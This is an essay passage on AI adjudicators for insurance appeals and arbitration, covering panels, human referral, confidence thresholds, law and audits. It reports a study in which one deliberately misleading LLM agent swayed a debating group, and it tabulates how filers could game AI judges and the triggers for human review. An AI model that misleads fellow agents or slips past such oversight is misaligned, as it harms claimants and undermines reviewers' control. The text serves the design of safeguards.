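1. An AI adjudicator reads the file in its usual order and answers each coverage question separately.
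2. A fresh run of the same model reads the file in a different order. In a two-party dispute, the parties' arguments change places. In an insurance appeal, the letter and the original refusal can change places, as can the medical documents.
3. Another fresh run reads a neutral paraphrase of the letter, with the medical documents unchanged. The insurer first checks that the paraphrase has kept the facts.
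4. Models from two other developers do the same three readings, without seeing anyone else's answers.
5. Ordinary software compares the nine sets of answers, question by question.
6. The insurer issues the decision only if all nine agree. Otherwise a human takes over the case.

Comparing the answers to each question matters because two readings of an appeal can both lead to refusal, but for different reasons. If one refusal is based on the physiotherapy being too short and the other only on an objection to the earlier scan, the insurer doesn't yet have a reason it can give the patient.

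Researchers disagree about whether swapping the order is worth the extra work. Khan and colleagues recommended it after their judges favoured one position. Kenton and colleagues' judges often favoured one position too, but using both orders didn't significantly change the judges' average accuracy. Kenton and colleagues concluded that putting the answers in random order was sufficient. That makes sense for an experiment, where errors in the two directions cancel out over many questions. But a patient has only one appeal, and if its outcome depends on the order, a random order leaves it to chance, while reading the appeal in both orders reveals the problem.

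The main difficulty with requiring nine readings to agree is that a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same case. In Suttle and Lillis's hard legal cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer 97% of the time. Suppose all three models normally agree on every appeal, and each reading independently differs from the usual answer 3% of the time. All nine readings would then give that answer in only 76% of cases (0.97⁹). About 240 of the 1,000 weekly appeals would go to staff, who can read only 150.

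Three readings would produce about 87 such appeals. Each model would read the file once, with a different order and wording. If the readings disagreed, the insurer wouldn't know whether the model, the order or the wording was responsible, but it could still send the case to a person. It can run all nine readings on a small sample to look for causes. Three readings miss more cases in which presentation matters, so the insurer should use all nine where a wrong decision would do serious harm.

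### When agreement proves little

The case for using several models depends on the models making different mistakes. Suppose three models each decide 10% of appeals wrongly. If their mistakes are independent, then out of 1,000 appeals, all three will be wrong in one and right in 729, so a unanimous decision is wrong about once in 730 times.

Now suppose half of each model's mistakes have a common cause, such as all three accepting a fluent description of physiotherapy without looking for the record. Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three are wrong together in about 50 of 1,000 appeals, and roughly one in 17 unanimous decisions is wrong. The models also agree more often, in 86% of appeals instead of 73%, so an insurer that measured quality by the rate of agreement would prefer the worse panel.

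Models from different developers can easily share mistakes. They are trained on much of the same text, so they may all rate the same rare diagnosis as implausible or favour polished AI prose. Paired tests, order swaps and paraphrases can't reveal a bias towards one conclusion that all the models share. They also don't help with a forged certificate, which looks equally genuine to every model. Calling the clinic would do more to detect the forgery than adding a fourth model.

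Some of the best evidence on mixed panels comes from Carro and colleagues, who told some AI judges something true about a topic and others something false, then had them read a debate and discuss it. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels drawn from five different models, they abandoned a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed seven-judge panels from 58% to 64%. The accuracy of the panels of copies fell from 51% to 48%, which could be chance. The mixed judges also had different demographic descriptions in their instructions, so the choice of models may not explain the whole difference.

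When Carro and colleagues required three copies of an AI judge to agree, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%, mostly because panels with a correct majority abandoned the right answer during discussion. Separate votes were more accurate, and enlarging the panels from three to seven judges made no significant difference. Accuracy was low throughout because about half the judges started with a planted falsehood, but the results still suggest that an insurer shouldn't make its AI adjudicators reach a consensus.

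Discussion can also let a persuasive but mistaken member win over the rest. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When collaboration fails*, put one deliberately misleading agent into a group of LLMs that debated their answers. Its coherent, confident arguments lowered the group's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%. Adding agents or rounds of debate didn't reliably help. Letting agents retrieve documents could make things worse, because references made a flawed argument look more credible. The readings in the procedure above are safer if no adjudicator sees another's answer or reasons until all have finished.

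### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private dispute resolution, already offers an AI arbitrator that considers submissions from both sides. AAA (2025) launched it on 3 November for two-party construction disputes that rely only on documents. AAA trained it on more than 1,500 of its construction awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm. AAA's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), in force since 18 February, cover any two-party dispute on its online platform, but AAA's web page on the service, *AI Arbitrator*, still describes it as a tool for documents-only construction cases.

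Both parties have to agree to use it. The claimant pays $2,500 and files arguments, evidence and legal authorities. The other party has ten business days to respond, and the claimant then has ten more to reply. A counterclaim costs another $2,500 and adds a further round. If one party files nothing, the case usually goes ahead, which can leave the AI with only the other side's submissions.

The parties can correct the AI's understanding at two points. The AI first summarises each party's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and that party confirms or edits the summary. It then produces a timeline and an account of the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, on which both parties can comment. These checks are a good way to catch a missed exhibit or a wrong date, because the parties know the file best. But a party could also use a correction to make its case more persuasive.

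Only the human arbitrator sees the AI's analysis of the key issues and its draft award. Under the AAA rules, the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite any part of the draft, and normally has to issue the award within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments. Afterwards the parties can ask for corrections only of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. So if the AI has summarised an argument correctly but given it too little weight, the losing party has no opportunity to object. AAA makes the human arbitrator responsible for finding such errors. The rules don't provide for a second reading in a different order or by a different model, though either could be done at little expense before the draft reaches the arbitrator.

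The system fits the assumptions behind opposing submissions better than an insurance appeal does. Each construction firm has money at stake and can answer the other, while AAA and the arbitrator have no direct stake in who wins. It is less certain that the firms are equally skilled, since one may have better lawyers or software.

AAA also sells a Resolution Simulator, which uses the same kind of analysis to predict an outcome from a single party's submission, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's article *The AI Arbitrator* (May 2026). It can help a firm decide whether to settle. It might also let a firm test several versions of its argument and file the one with the best predicted outcome, which could give it an advantage over an opponent that hasn't done the same.

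There is little evidence yet about how well the AI arbitrator works. Quinn Emanuel reports that it had produced no awards as of March 2026, partly because both parties must consent. Simson (2026) found in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator* that many lawyers were reluctant to be the first to use it. AAA now advertises "early results" of 20% to 25% faster resolution and savings of at least 35%, but it gave the same figures in October 2025, before the launch, and attributed them to early testing. The figure for speed also doesn't match AAA's estimate in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* that cases could take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a reduction of 40% to 50%. AAA seems to have published nothing on how often its human arbitrators change the AI's draft, or how often the draft would have been wrong.

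## Referral to a human decision-maker

A human arbitrator reviews every draft award that AAA's system writes, and the parties' fees pay for the arbitrator's time. The hypothetical insurer receives 1,000 appeals a week, but its staff can read only 150, so it has to choose which appeals a person sees.

Referral means passing a case from an AI adjudicator to a human who has authority to decide it. The chief executive quoted in Insurance Times' *The AI can recommend a course of action* insists that the claims handler makes the final decision, but that is true only if the handler reads the file and could decide otherwise. A handler who signs forty refusals in a batch has left those decisions to the AI. Referral differs from an appeal, which comes after the decision and only if the filer asks. Most patients never appeal, so an insurer that skips referral will rarely have to look at a case again.

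### Choosing which cases a person reads

Suppose the AI adjudicator gets 120 of the 1,000 appeals wrong, and staff correct 70% of the errors they see. Both rates are invented. If the insurer refers 150 random appeals to staff, about 18 contain an error and staff correct about 13. If it instead uses a trigger that selects 150 appeals with a 40% error rate, staff see 60 errors and correct 42.

| How the insurer picks 150 appeals | Errors staff see | Errors staff correct | Errors left |
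|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18 | 13 | 107 |
| With a trigger that finds a 40% error rate | 60 | 42 | 78 |
| With the same trigger, but hurried staff who correct only 20% | 60 | 12 | 108 |

A good trigger more than triples the benefit of selecting appeals at random, but careless review eliminates the whole gain. Staff can also introduce new errors. If they wrongly reverse 5% of the AI's correct decisions, they add about seven errors under random selection, which halves its benefit. They add four or five when the trigger selects the appeals, because the AI decided fewer of those correctly.

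Filers will react to whatever trigger for human review the insurer uses. Some will want a person to decide their claim because the AI is about to refuse it, while others will want to avoid human review because they have tailored their letter to the AI.

| Trigger | How a filer could provoke it | How a filer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The filer's request | Ask | Don't ask |
| High stakes | Inflate the claim or call it urgent | Split a large claim into small ones |
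| Any proposed denial | File a weak appeal | Persuade the AI to grant it |
| Low confidence | Include unclear or conflicting facts | Copy the style of letters that the AI confidently grants |
| Disagreement between readings | Write a letter that models read differently | Persuade every model |
| Random selection | File repeatedly | No way to avoid it |

A patient who requests human review may know something the AI doesn't. The patient with the numb foot, for example, knows that the form had no field for her new symptom. But drafting software can add "I request human review" to every letter, and if all 1,000 patients ask, staff again have to choose which 150 to review. Requests are more useful if the insurer first sends the patient its proposed refusal with reasons and requires her to say which reason is wrong.

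High stakes are a poor guide to where the AI errs. If it errs as often in expensive cases as in cheap ones, referring the expensive ones to a person corrects no more errors than referring the same number at random, though they may be the errors that matter most. The insurer should judge the stakes from its own price list and the medical record, because the writer of a letter can call anything urgent. It needs the medical record as well as the price because a cheap drug can keep someone alive.

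Referring every proposed denial to a person protects patients with justified appeals. Some evidence suggests that denials deserve this attention. Mello and colleagues cite a study of Medicare Advantage plans in which nearly 82% of appeals against a refused authorization succeeded. The share of all refusals that were wrong may be lower, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if a letter persuades the AI to grant a request, no person reviews the decision, so this safeguard doesn't catch wrongful grants.

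A filer would find it harder to control whether readings disagree, since that would require swaying models from several developers, though these models may share some biases.

Random selection finds the fewest errors, but it is the only trigger that a filer can't avoid by writing differently. The insurer could use 120 of its 150 places for flagged appeals and fill the other 30 at random from the rest. Staff would then correct about 35 errors instead of 42, but every appeal that the AI approves with confidence would have about a 3% chance of reaching a person. If a company filed 200 such appeals a month, staff would read about seven of them.

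When one bid in a tender is referred to a person, a person should also rescore all the other bids that could still win. Otherwise the rivals keep their AI scores, and the referred firm gains or loses from having a different scorer.

### Setting a confidence threshold

Low confidence is the trigger that researchers have studied most. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, showed how to set a threshold so that the verdicts above it agree with human verdicts at a chosen rate. Applied to the insurer, the method has five steps:

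1. Collect appeals that people have already decided. Jung and colleagues mostly used 500 cases.
2. Have the AI decide each one and record its confidence on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999, and count how often the AI disagreed with people on the cases above it.
4. Work out the highest true rate of disagreement that is still plausible given that count.
5. Lower the threshold step by step, and stop before this upper limit passes the target.

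For k disagreements in n cases, the upper limit is the largest rate R for which

P(Bin(n, R) ≤ k) ≥ δ

Bin(n, R) is the number of disagreements in n cases if the true disagreement rate is R, and δ is the accepted risk that the sample is misleading. Jung and colleagues set δ at 0.1.

Suppose the insurer wants at most 10% disagreement. At one threshold, 200 of its 500 cases qualify and the AI disagrees with people on 12 of them, or 6%. The upper limit is about 8.8%, so this threshold passes. At a looser threshold, 300 cases qualify and the AI disagrees on 24, or 8%. The upper limit is then about 10.4%, so the insurer keeps the stricter threshold and refers every case below it to a person.

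Jung and colleagues tested a system of three models on summaries with a target of 90% agreement, passing a case to a stronger model whenever the weaker one was unsure. The system accepted 56% of the cases and met the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data, as expected from the choice of δ. GPT-4 never met the target when it had to judge every case.

An insurer with the same result would refer about 440 appeals a week to staff who can read 150. Lowering the agreement target reduces referrals, but perhaps not by enough. On chatbot answers, the system accepted 79% of cases at a target of 80% agreement, and at that rate the insurer would still refer about 210 appeals a week. Newer models would very probably accept more, but the insurer can't set both the error rate and the workload in advance.

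The quality of the confidence score largely determines how many cases the AI can decide without referral. GPT-4's confidence scores were too high, whether Jung and colleagues took them from its output probabilities or asked the model for them. They got a better score by showing the model examples of one person's past judgements and asking for a verdict. They repeated this for five people and averaged the results. This halved GPT-4's calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and how often people agreed with it. The method also assumes that disagreement falls as confidence rises. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, found that this isn't always true, and trained a separate estimator that met the targets more often.

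Some uncertain appeals don't need a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) set two thresholds for LLMs that check factual answers. A model that misses the first threshold searches the web and tries again. If it also misses the second, it sets the case aside for a human. An insurer could likewise search its payment records before using one of its 150 places for human review. Badshah and colleagues didn't test the human stage.

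A stronger model can also handle some of the referred cases. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the decision model Jev settle the cases it was confident about and referred the rest to GPT-6. On 1,610 pairs of answers, Jev referred 31%, and the combination was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. On two harder sets of questions, with thresholds set from only 100 labelled cases each, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but Jev had to refer 74% of cases. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) trains a separate model to predict where the AI will err and sends those posts to human reviewers.

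The guarantee covers only agreement with people, who may themselves be wrong or swayed by style. It also limits only the average error rate across accepted appeals. If one accepted appeal in 20 concerns a rare disease and the AI gets 40% of those wrong, the insurer still meets a 10% target as long as the error rate on the other appeals is no higher than about 8%.

### When filers adapt

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the ones used to set the threshold. Jung and colleagues tested it on answers from chatbots that were not in the original 500 cases, and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. That is reassuring, but nobody had written those answers to persuade the judge.

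Suppose the insurer's AI confidently decides 600 appeals a week and gets 60 wrong, which meets a 10% target. Appeal-writing companies then find a style that lifts another 50 unjustified appeals above the confidence threshold, and the AI grants them all. It now decides 650 appeals and gets 110 wrong, or 17%. Referrals have fallen from 400 to 350, so the insurer's managers may well think the system has improved.

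*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) reports that, in tests of LLMs, the link between a judge's score and the true quality of the answers breaks when their style changes, even if the questions stay the same. Li and colleagues found a related effect when they compared Jev's confidence in wrong and correct verdicts. Jev was less confident in the wrong verdict 84% of the time when the answers had similar styles, but only 76% of the time when the worse answer had the more elaborate style. Guessing would give 50%. A more accurate judge can still be confident in its errors. GPT-6 was more accurate than Jev overall, but it had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 25% to 41% of its errors on pairs of answers, compared with 12% to 21% for Jev.

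Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether two small models kept to a 10% error target when the topics, the mix of correct answers and the options on offer changed. Their best method missed the target in 3 to 5 of 27 tests. A threshold on the models' highest probability, set with the same statistical care, missed it in 5 to 15. They point out that no guarantee is possible for a change nobody has seen before, and none of the changes they tested came from people trying to win.

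Two methods offer partial defences. Saeed and colleagues found that tracking how often the model gives each answer caught 95% to 99% of changes in the mix of correct answers, which other detectors missed. If an insurer's rate of confident grants rose from 35% to 40% in a month, it would have reason to investigate, though a genuine rise in good appeals would look the same. *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the guarantee to people who alter their inputs in response to the model, provided that its designers have roughly anticipated the alterations. An insurer could try this by rewriting its 500 test appeals in the styles that commercial services use. It would still have to reset the threshold regularly with fresh human decisions, including some on appeals that the AI was confident about.

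### When the law requires a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Privacy Track's *Automated Individual Decision-Making* lists three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The exceptions are narrower for health data, so a European health insurer would usually need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

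The Dutch data protection authority enforced the rule in August 2026, when it fined Uber €824,990,000 for decisions made without human involvement (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). Uber's software had suspended drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings between 2018 and 2022, and 171 French drivers had complained (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber has appealed (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

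It is less clear how much a human has to do. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender then draws strongly on that score. By the same reasoning, an insurer may still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR if its human reviewer nearly always follows the AI.

The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". An organisation may now make significant decisions by AI alone if it tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. The old restrictions still largely apply to health and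 other sensitive data. A British insurer may let AI alone decide an appeal over a scan only if the patient explicitly consents, or if the insurer can show both a substantial public interest and that a contract or law makes the decision necessary.

These safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. An organisation can therefore avoid them by involving a person meaningfully, or by claiming that it has done so. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report for London councils, advises against token reviews and recommends that reviewers be competent and act in good time. The ICO published draft guidance on this point in March 2026, and its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in November.

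American state laws mostly use a proposed denial as the trigger. KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) summarises several of them:

- **California:** only a licensed physician or a competent licensed health professional may make the final decision on medical necessity.
- **Arizona:** a health care provider must independently review a claim or a prior authorization request before the insurer denies it.
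- **Nebraska:** an AI's output can't be the sole basis for denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity.
- **Texas:** insurers may not use AI to make adverse decisions on medical necessity at all, only for administrative support and fraud detection.

These laws sensibly prioritize protecting patients from wrongful denials. As KLRD describes them, none of the four requires a person to review what the AI grants. They also create a lot of work. If the AI proposes to refuse 600 of the 1,000 weekly appeals, staff have to review 600 instead of 150. The 75 hours that gave them half an hour for each of 150 appeals would give them seven and a half minutes for each of the 600.

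The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and those that help judges apply the law. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand and override the output. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An amendment postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The high-risk list covers pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance but doesn't mention private insurers' claims decisions.

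### Content appeals under the Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online platform that removes a post must tell the user why and whether it used automated means. The user then has at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decision on the complaint, and the platform may not rely solely on automated means. However, supervision requires less than reading each case, and the Act doesn't define how closely staff must look.

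A user who loses can take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. The body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Its decision doesn't bind the platform, and the user can also go to court. The user pays nothing or a small fee. The platform covers the body's fees if the user wins, and a user who loses doesn't have to reimburse the platform unless they acted in clear bad faith.

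The chain helps people with justified complaints, but the same features make it easy to flood with unfounded ones. To prevent this, the Act requires platforms to temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones. The platform must warn the person first and consider how many and what share of their complaints were baseless, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what the person intended.

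AI weakens this rule because an LLM can make a baseless complaint look plausible. A user whose post was a plain threat can submit four well-organised paragraphs on satire and political speech. A moderator may reject the complaint, but would hesitate to call it manifestly unfounded. The rule is still useful against someone who sends the same hopeless complaint fifty times, but like any limit per person, it does little against complaints spread over thousands of accounts.

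### Rubber-stamping

All these laws assume that the person would notice a mistake. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion without properly checking it, makes that doubtful. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

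Unlike radiologists in an experiment, who look at the image, reviewers at work may approve a decision without examining the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had flagged treatments that didn't match an approved diagnosis, and the doctors signed off the denials in batches. Cigna disputed the account and described the software as a simple sorting tool that speeds up payments. At 1.2 seconds each, the hypothetical insurer's staff would clear 600 proposed refusals in 12 minutes. There seem to be no public figures on review times at insurers that use LLMs.

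Other evidence comes from recruitment. According to Chambers, the ICO spoke to 30 British employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably relying on solely automated decisions. Inside Privacy reports that many of them had described their tools as decision-support. They may have believed this, since an employer who sees a recruiter's name on every rejection can easily assume that the recruiter chose whom to reject.

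*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask. Green also argues that requiring oversight does harm, because it makes a flawed system look safe and shifts blame from the officials who bought it to the clerk who signed off on its decision. He would require an agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then open the justification and evidence to public scrutiny.

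Much of the research behind Green's argument concerned risk scores, which give a reviewer little to check. An LLM can cite the page of the medical record behind each reason, which should make errors easier to find, but it can also write a fluent justification for a wrong answer, which might make them harder to find. So Green's demand for evidence seems right for LLMs too. The insurer's 70% correction rate is an assumption, and if the true rate is closer to 20%, its review achieves almost nothing.

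### Making the review real

The simplest remedy is a minimum time per case. At ten minutes each, 600 proposed refusals would take 100 hours a week to review, and the insurer's staff have 75. The insurer would have to hire people, let appeals wait or have the AI propose fewer refusals. That is inconvenient, but it exposes a staff shortage that would stay hidden if reviewers signed quickly. A reviewer could still leave a file open without reading it, so the insurer should also have her record which page of the file supports each reason.

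Another remedy is to have the reviewer reach a view before she sees the AI's. Mello and colleagues want insurers to attest that AI handles only straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-written summary of the file or an AI recommendation to deny. They accept that this saves less time. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of answering before seeing the AI's answer with 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first makes reviewers more independent, which helps only if their own judgement is good.

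Hiding the AI's recommendation also fails if the reviewer can guess it. If a law sends her only proposed denials, she can infer that the AI would deny every appeal she sees. The insurer can fix this by mixing in appeals that the AI would grant, such as the 30 it picks at random.

The reviewer also needs to be able to change the result. The ICO expects reviewers to have both the authority and the capability to do so, according to Guildwise HQ's *Where a small business should stop automating* (2026). Formal authority may not be enough. STAT reported in 2023 that managers at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm had predicted. UnitedHealth said the tool was only a guide and didn't decide coverage. If STAT's account is right, employees could formally overrule the algorithm, but they put their jobs at risk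 by doing so.

The insurer can check for this by counting how often reviewers overrule the AI. If its trigger selects appeals with a 40% error rate and staff correct 70% of the errors, they should overrule the AI in at least 28% of referred cases. A rate of 2% would mean that the trigger is poor, that staff are accepting the AI's decisions without checking them properly, or that they are afraid to disagree.

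### Reviewers can be persuaded too

A letter that fools the AI may also fool the person who checks it. Shin and colleagues found in experiments that polishing by ChatGPT made people more inclined to offer compensation. Suppose that persuasive letters cause half of the 60 errors the insurer's staff see, and that staff correct only 35% of that half. They would then correct about 32 errors a week instead of 42.

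Human reviewers have one advantage because they can ring the clinic or ask the patient a question that the form's designers didn't think of, and the answer doesn't depend on how well the letter is written. It may also help if the reviewer starts with the verified facts and the medical records, writes down a provisional answer, and only then opens the letter. She would still learn about the numb foot, but she would have to explain why it changed her mind.

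## Auditing decisions after they are made

A reviewer who reads one appeal at a time can correct the decision on that appeal, but she can't tell whether the AI would have refused the same patient if the letter had been plainer. She also sees few wrongful grants, because a patient who gets her scan has no reason to complain. Finding these mistakes requires an audit, which checks a system's decisions in bulk to measure how often it errs and in whose favour. A bias that changes one decision in 50 shows up across several hundred files but not in a single one. An audit can also show that errors began on a particular date, such as the day a vendor updated the model.

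### The records an audit needs

| Record | How an auditor uses it |
|---|---|
| Original submission, with attachments | To decide the case again from what the filer sent |
| Extracted facts | To see whether the AI misread the file or misapplied the rule |
| Model version | To find every case that a faulty version decided |
| Instructions | To tell a bad instruction from a bad model |
| Output, with reasons | To compare the AI's decision with an expert's |
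| Human changes | To measure how often staff corrected the AI, and how often they made things worse |

If the clinic's notes show six weeks of physiotherapy and the extracted facts list four, the AI misread the notes. If the extracted facts correctly list six and the AI still refused the scan for too little physiotherapy, the error is in the instructions or in how the AI applied them. An insurer that kept only the refusal letter couldn't tell which error had occurred.

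The model's name and version are not enough to reconstruct a decision. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, made this point to state regulators in August 2026, according to minutes from NAIC (2026). Besides the model, an AI system may include instructions, retrieved information, memory and tools, and a vendor's update can change the system's behaviour even when the insurer has changed nothing. The insurer should therefore record which documents the AI read, and in what order, as well as the model's name and version.

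An auditor with complete records may still be unable to rerun a case, because vendors withdraw old models, as Google did with Gemini 3 Pro. An insurer should test each version while it is in use, or get a contractual right to keep testing it after the vendor withdraws it. Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be hard to get from vendors.

### Deciding a random sample again

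The most direct audit has experts decide a sample of cases afresh.

1. List every decision in the period, including grants, refusals that nobody appealed and decisions that staff changed.
2. Have someone outside the claims department draw cases from the list at random.
3. Give each file to two experts without the original decision, and let a third settle disagreements.
4. Count wrongful grants and wrongful denials separately.
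5. Calculate the margin of error.

For an error rate p in a sample of n cases, the margin at 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If the experts find 40 errors in a sample of 400 cases, the sample's error rate is 10% and the margin is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 7% and 13%. The margin depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on whether the insurer made 10,000 decisions or a million. Halving the margin requires four times as many cases.

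The formula does not work if the experts find no errors, because it then gives a margin of zero. They can instead calculate how high the true error rate could be before a clean sample became implausible. With a true error rate of r, the chance of 300 correct decisions in a row is (1 − r)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when r is about 1%. If the experts find no errors in 300 cases, they can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of cases gives approximately the same upper limit as the full calculation. A council that awards 30 contracts a year and finds no errors can say only that its error rate is below about 10%, so small public buyers would have to pool their records to establish a lower limit.

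A random sample of all decisions can contain too few of the important ones. Medicare Advantage plans refuse about 8% of prior authorization requests, so a random sample of 400 decisions would include about 31 refusals. It is better to sample refusals and grants separately and then weight the results. The same goes for cases involving rare diseases. If a sample contains 20 such cases and the AI got eight wrong, the estimated error rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 21 points.

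Experts also make mistakes, and they can make more of them than an accurate AI does. If the AI errs in 2% of cases and a lone expert misjudges 5%, the measured error rate will be nearly 7%. The second and third experts are meant to reduce this problem, but they add staff time. With two or three experts spending half an hour each on a case, 400 cases take at least 400 hours, more than five weeks of the hypothetical insurer's staff time. Spread over a year, the 400 cases come to about eight a week.

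### Why reversal rates mislead

The share of appealed refusals that an insurer reverses is much easier to obtain. In 2024, Medicare Advantage plans refused 4.1 million of nearly 53 million requests in full or in part, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 80.7% of those. These figures don't establish that four in five of all refusals were wrong, or that most patients accepted the refusal.

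Suppose an insurer refuses 1,000 requests, patients appeal ten of them, and the insurer reverses eight. Despite the 80% reversal rate, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from eight (0.8%), if the 990 unappealed refusals were all correct, to 998 (99.8%), if all 990 were mistakes.

The table shows the same calculation for real figures, assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake and every refusal the insurer upheld was right.

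| Refusals | Appealed | Reversed on appeal | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9.3% | 97.8% |
| Medicare Advantage requests for nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17.1% | 99.1% |

The last row comes from HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general on short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. Even the lowest figures are less reliable than they look. KFF points out that a reversal may mean the first request lacked a required document, in which case the refusal may have been correct based on the file the insurer had.

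A random sample can narrow these ranges. The HHS Office of Inspector General (OIG) took one from the refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued during a week in June 2019. Coding experts and physicians reviewed 250 refused requests, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If this was a simple random sample, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points.

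Over all of 2019, patients appealed only 7.5% of refusals, and insurers reversed more than 80% of those, or at least 6 of every 100 refusals overall. If all the reversed refusals were mistakes and the inspectors' 13% error rate held all year, about 7 more in every 100 were wrong and stayed in force. About 8% of the unappealed refusals would then have been wrong, compared with more than 80% of the appealed ones. This estimate is rough because the two sources cover different insurers and periods, but it shows how unrepresentative appeals can be. The inspectors sampled only refusals, so their study can't measure how often insurers approved care they should have refused.

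Reversal rates also vary with the type of care. The 19 insurers that reversed 95% of appealed nursing-facility refusals reversed only 36% of those for long-term care hospitals in the same month, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. For inpatient rehabilitation, the figure was 43%, with rates ranging from 14% to 86%, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA).

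The newest figures come from KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal Affordable Care Act marketplace. The 67% figure covers only non-urgent requests to the largest insurers and is weighted by enrolment, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%. The differences between programmes may partly reflect who checks the insurer. When a Medicare Advantage plan upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The inspector general has suggested that this encourages plans to review first appeals more carefully.

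A reversal rate can change even if the AI adjudicator's accuracy doesn't. If AI makes appeals easier to file and more people with weak cases file them, the rate will fall. An insurer can also lower it by rejecting more appeals, so a regulator that set a low reversal rate as a target would reward insurers for rejecting appeals.

### Paired tests on a live system

A random sample shows how often decisions are wrong, but not whether presentation caused the errors. Paired tests can show that, and Priest's experiment on bank complaints is a good template, although Priest gave the complaints directly to AI models. A live test sends pairs of claims through the insurer's whole system, including its forms, document search and coverage rules, any of which might add or remove a presentation effect.

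1. Draw 400 recently closed appeals at random.
2. Write a second version of each letter that changes one feature, such as fluency, length or the order of the paragraphs. Leave the medical records alone.
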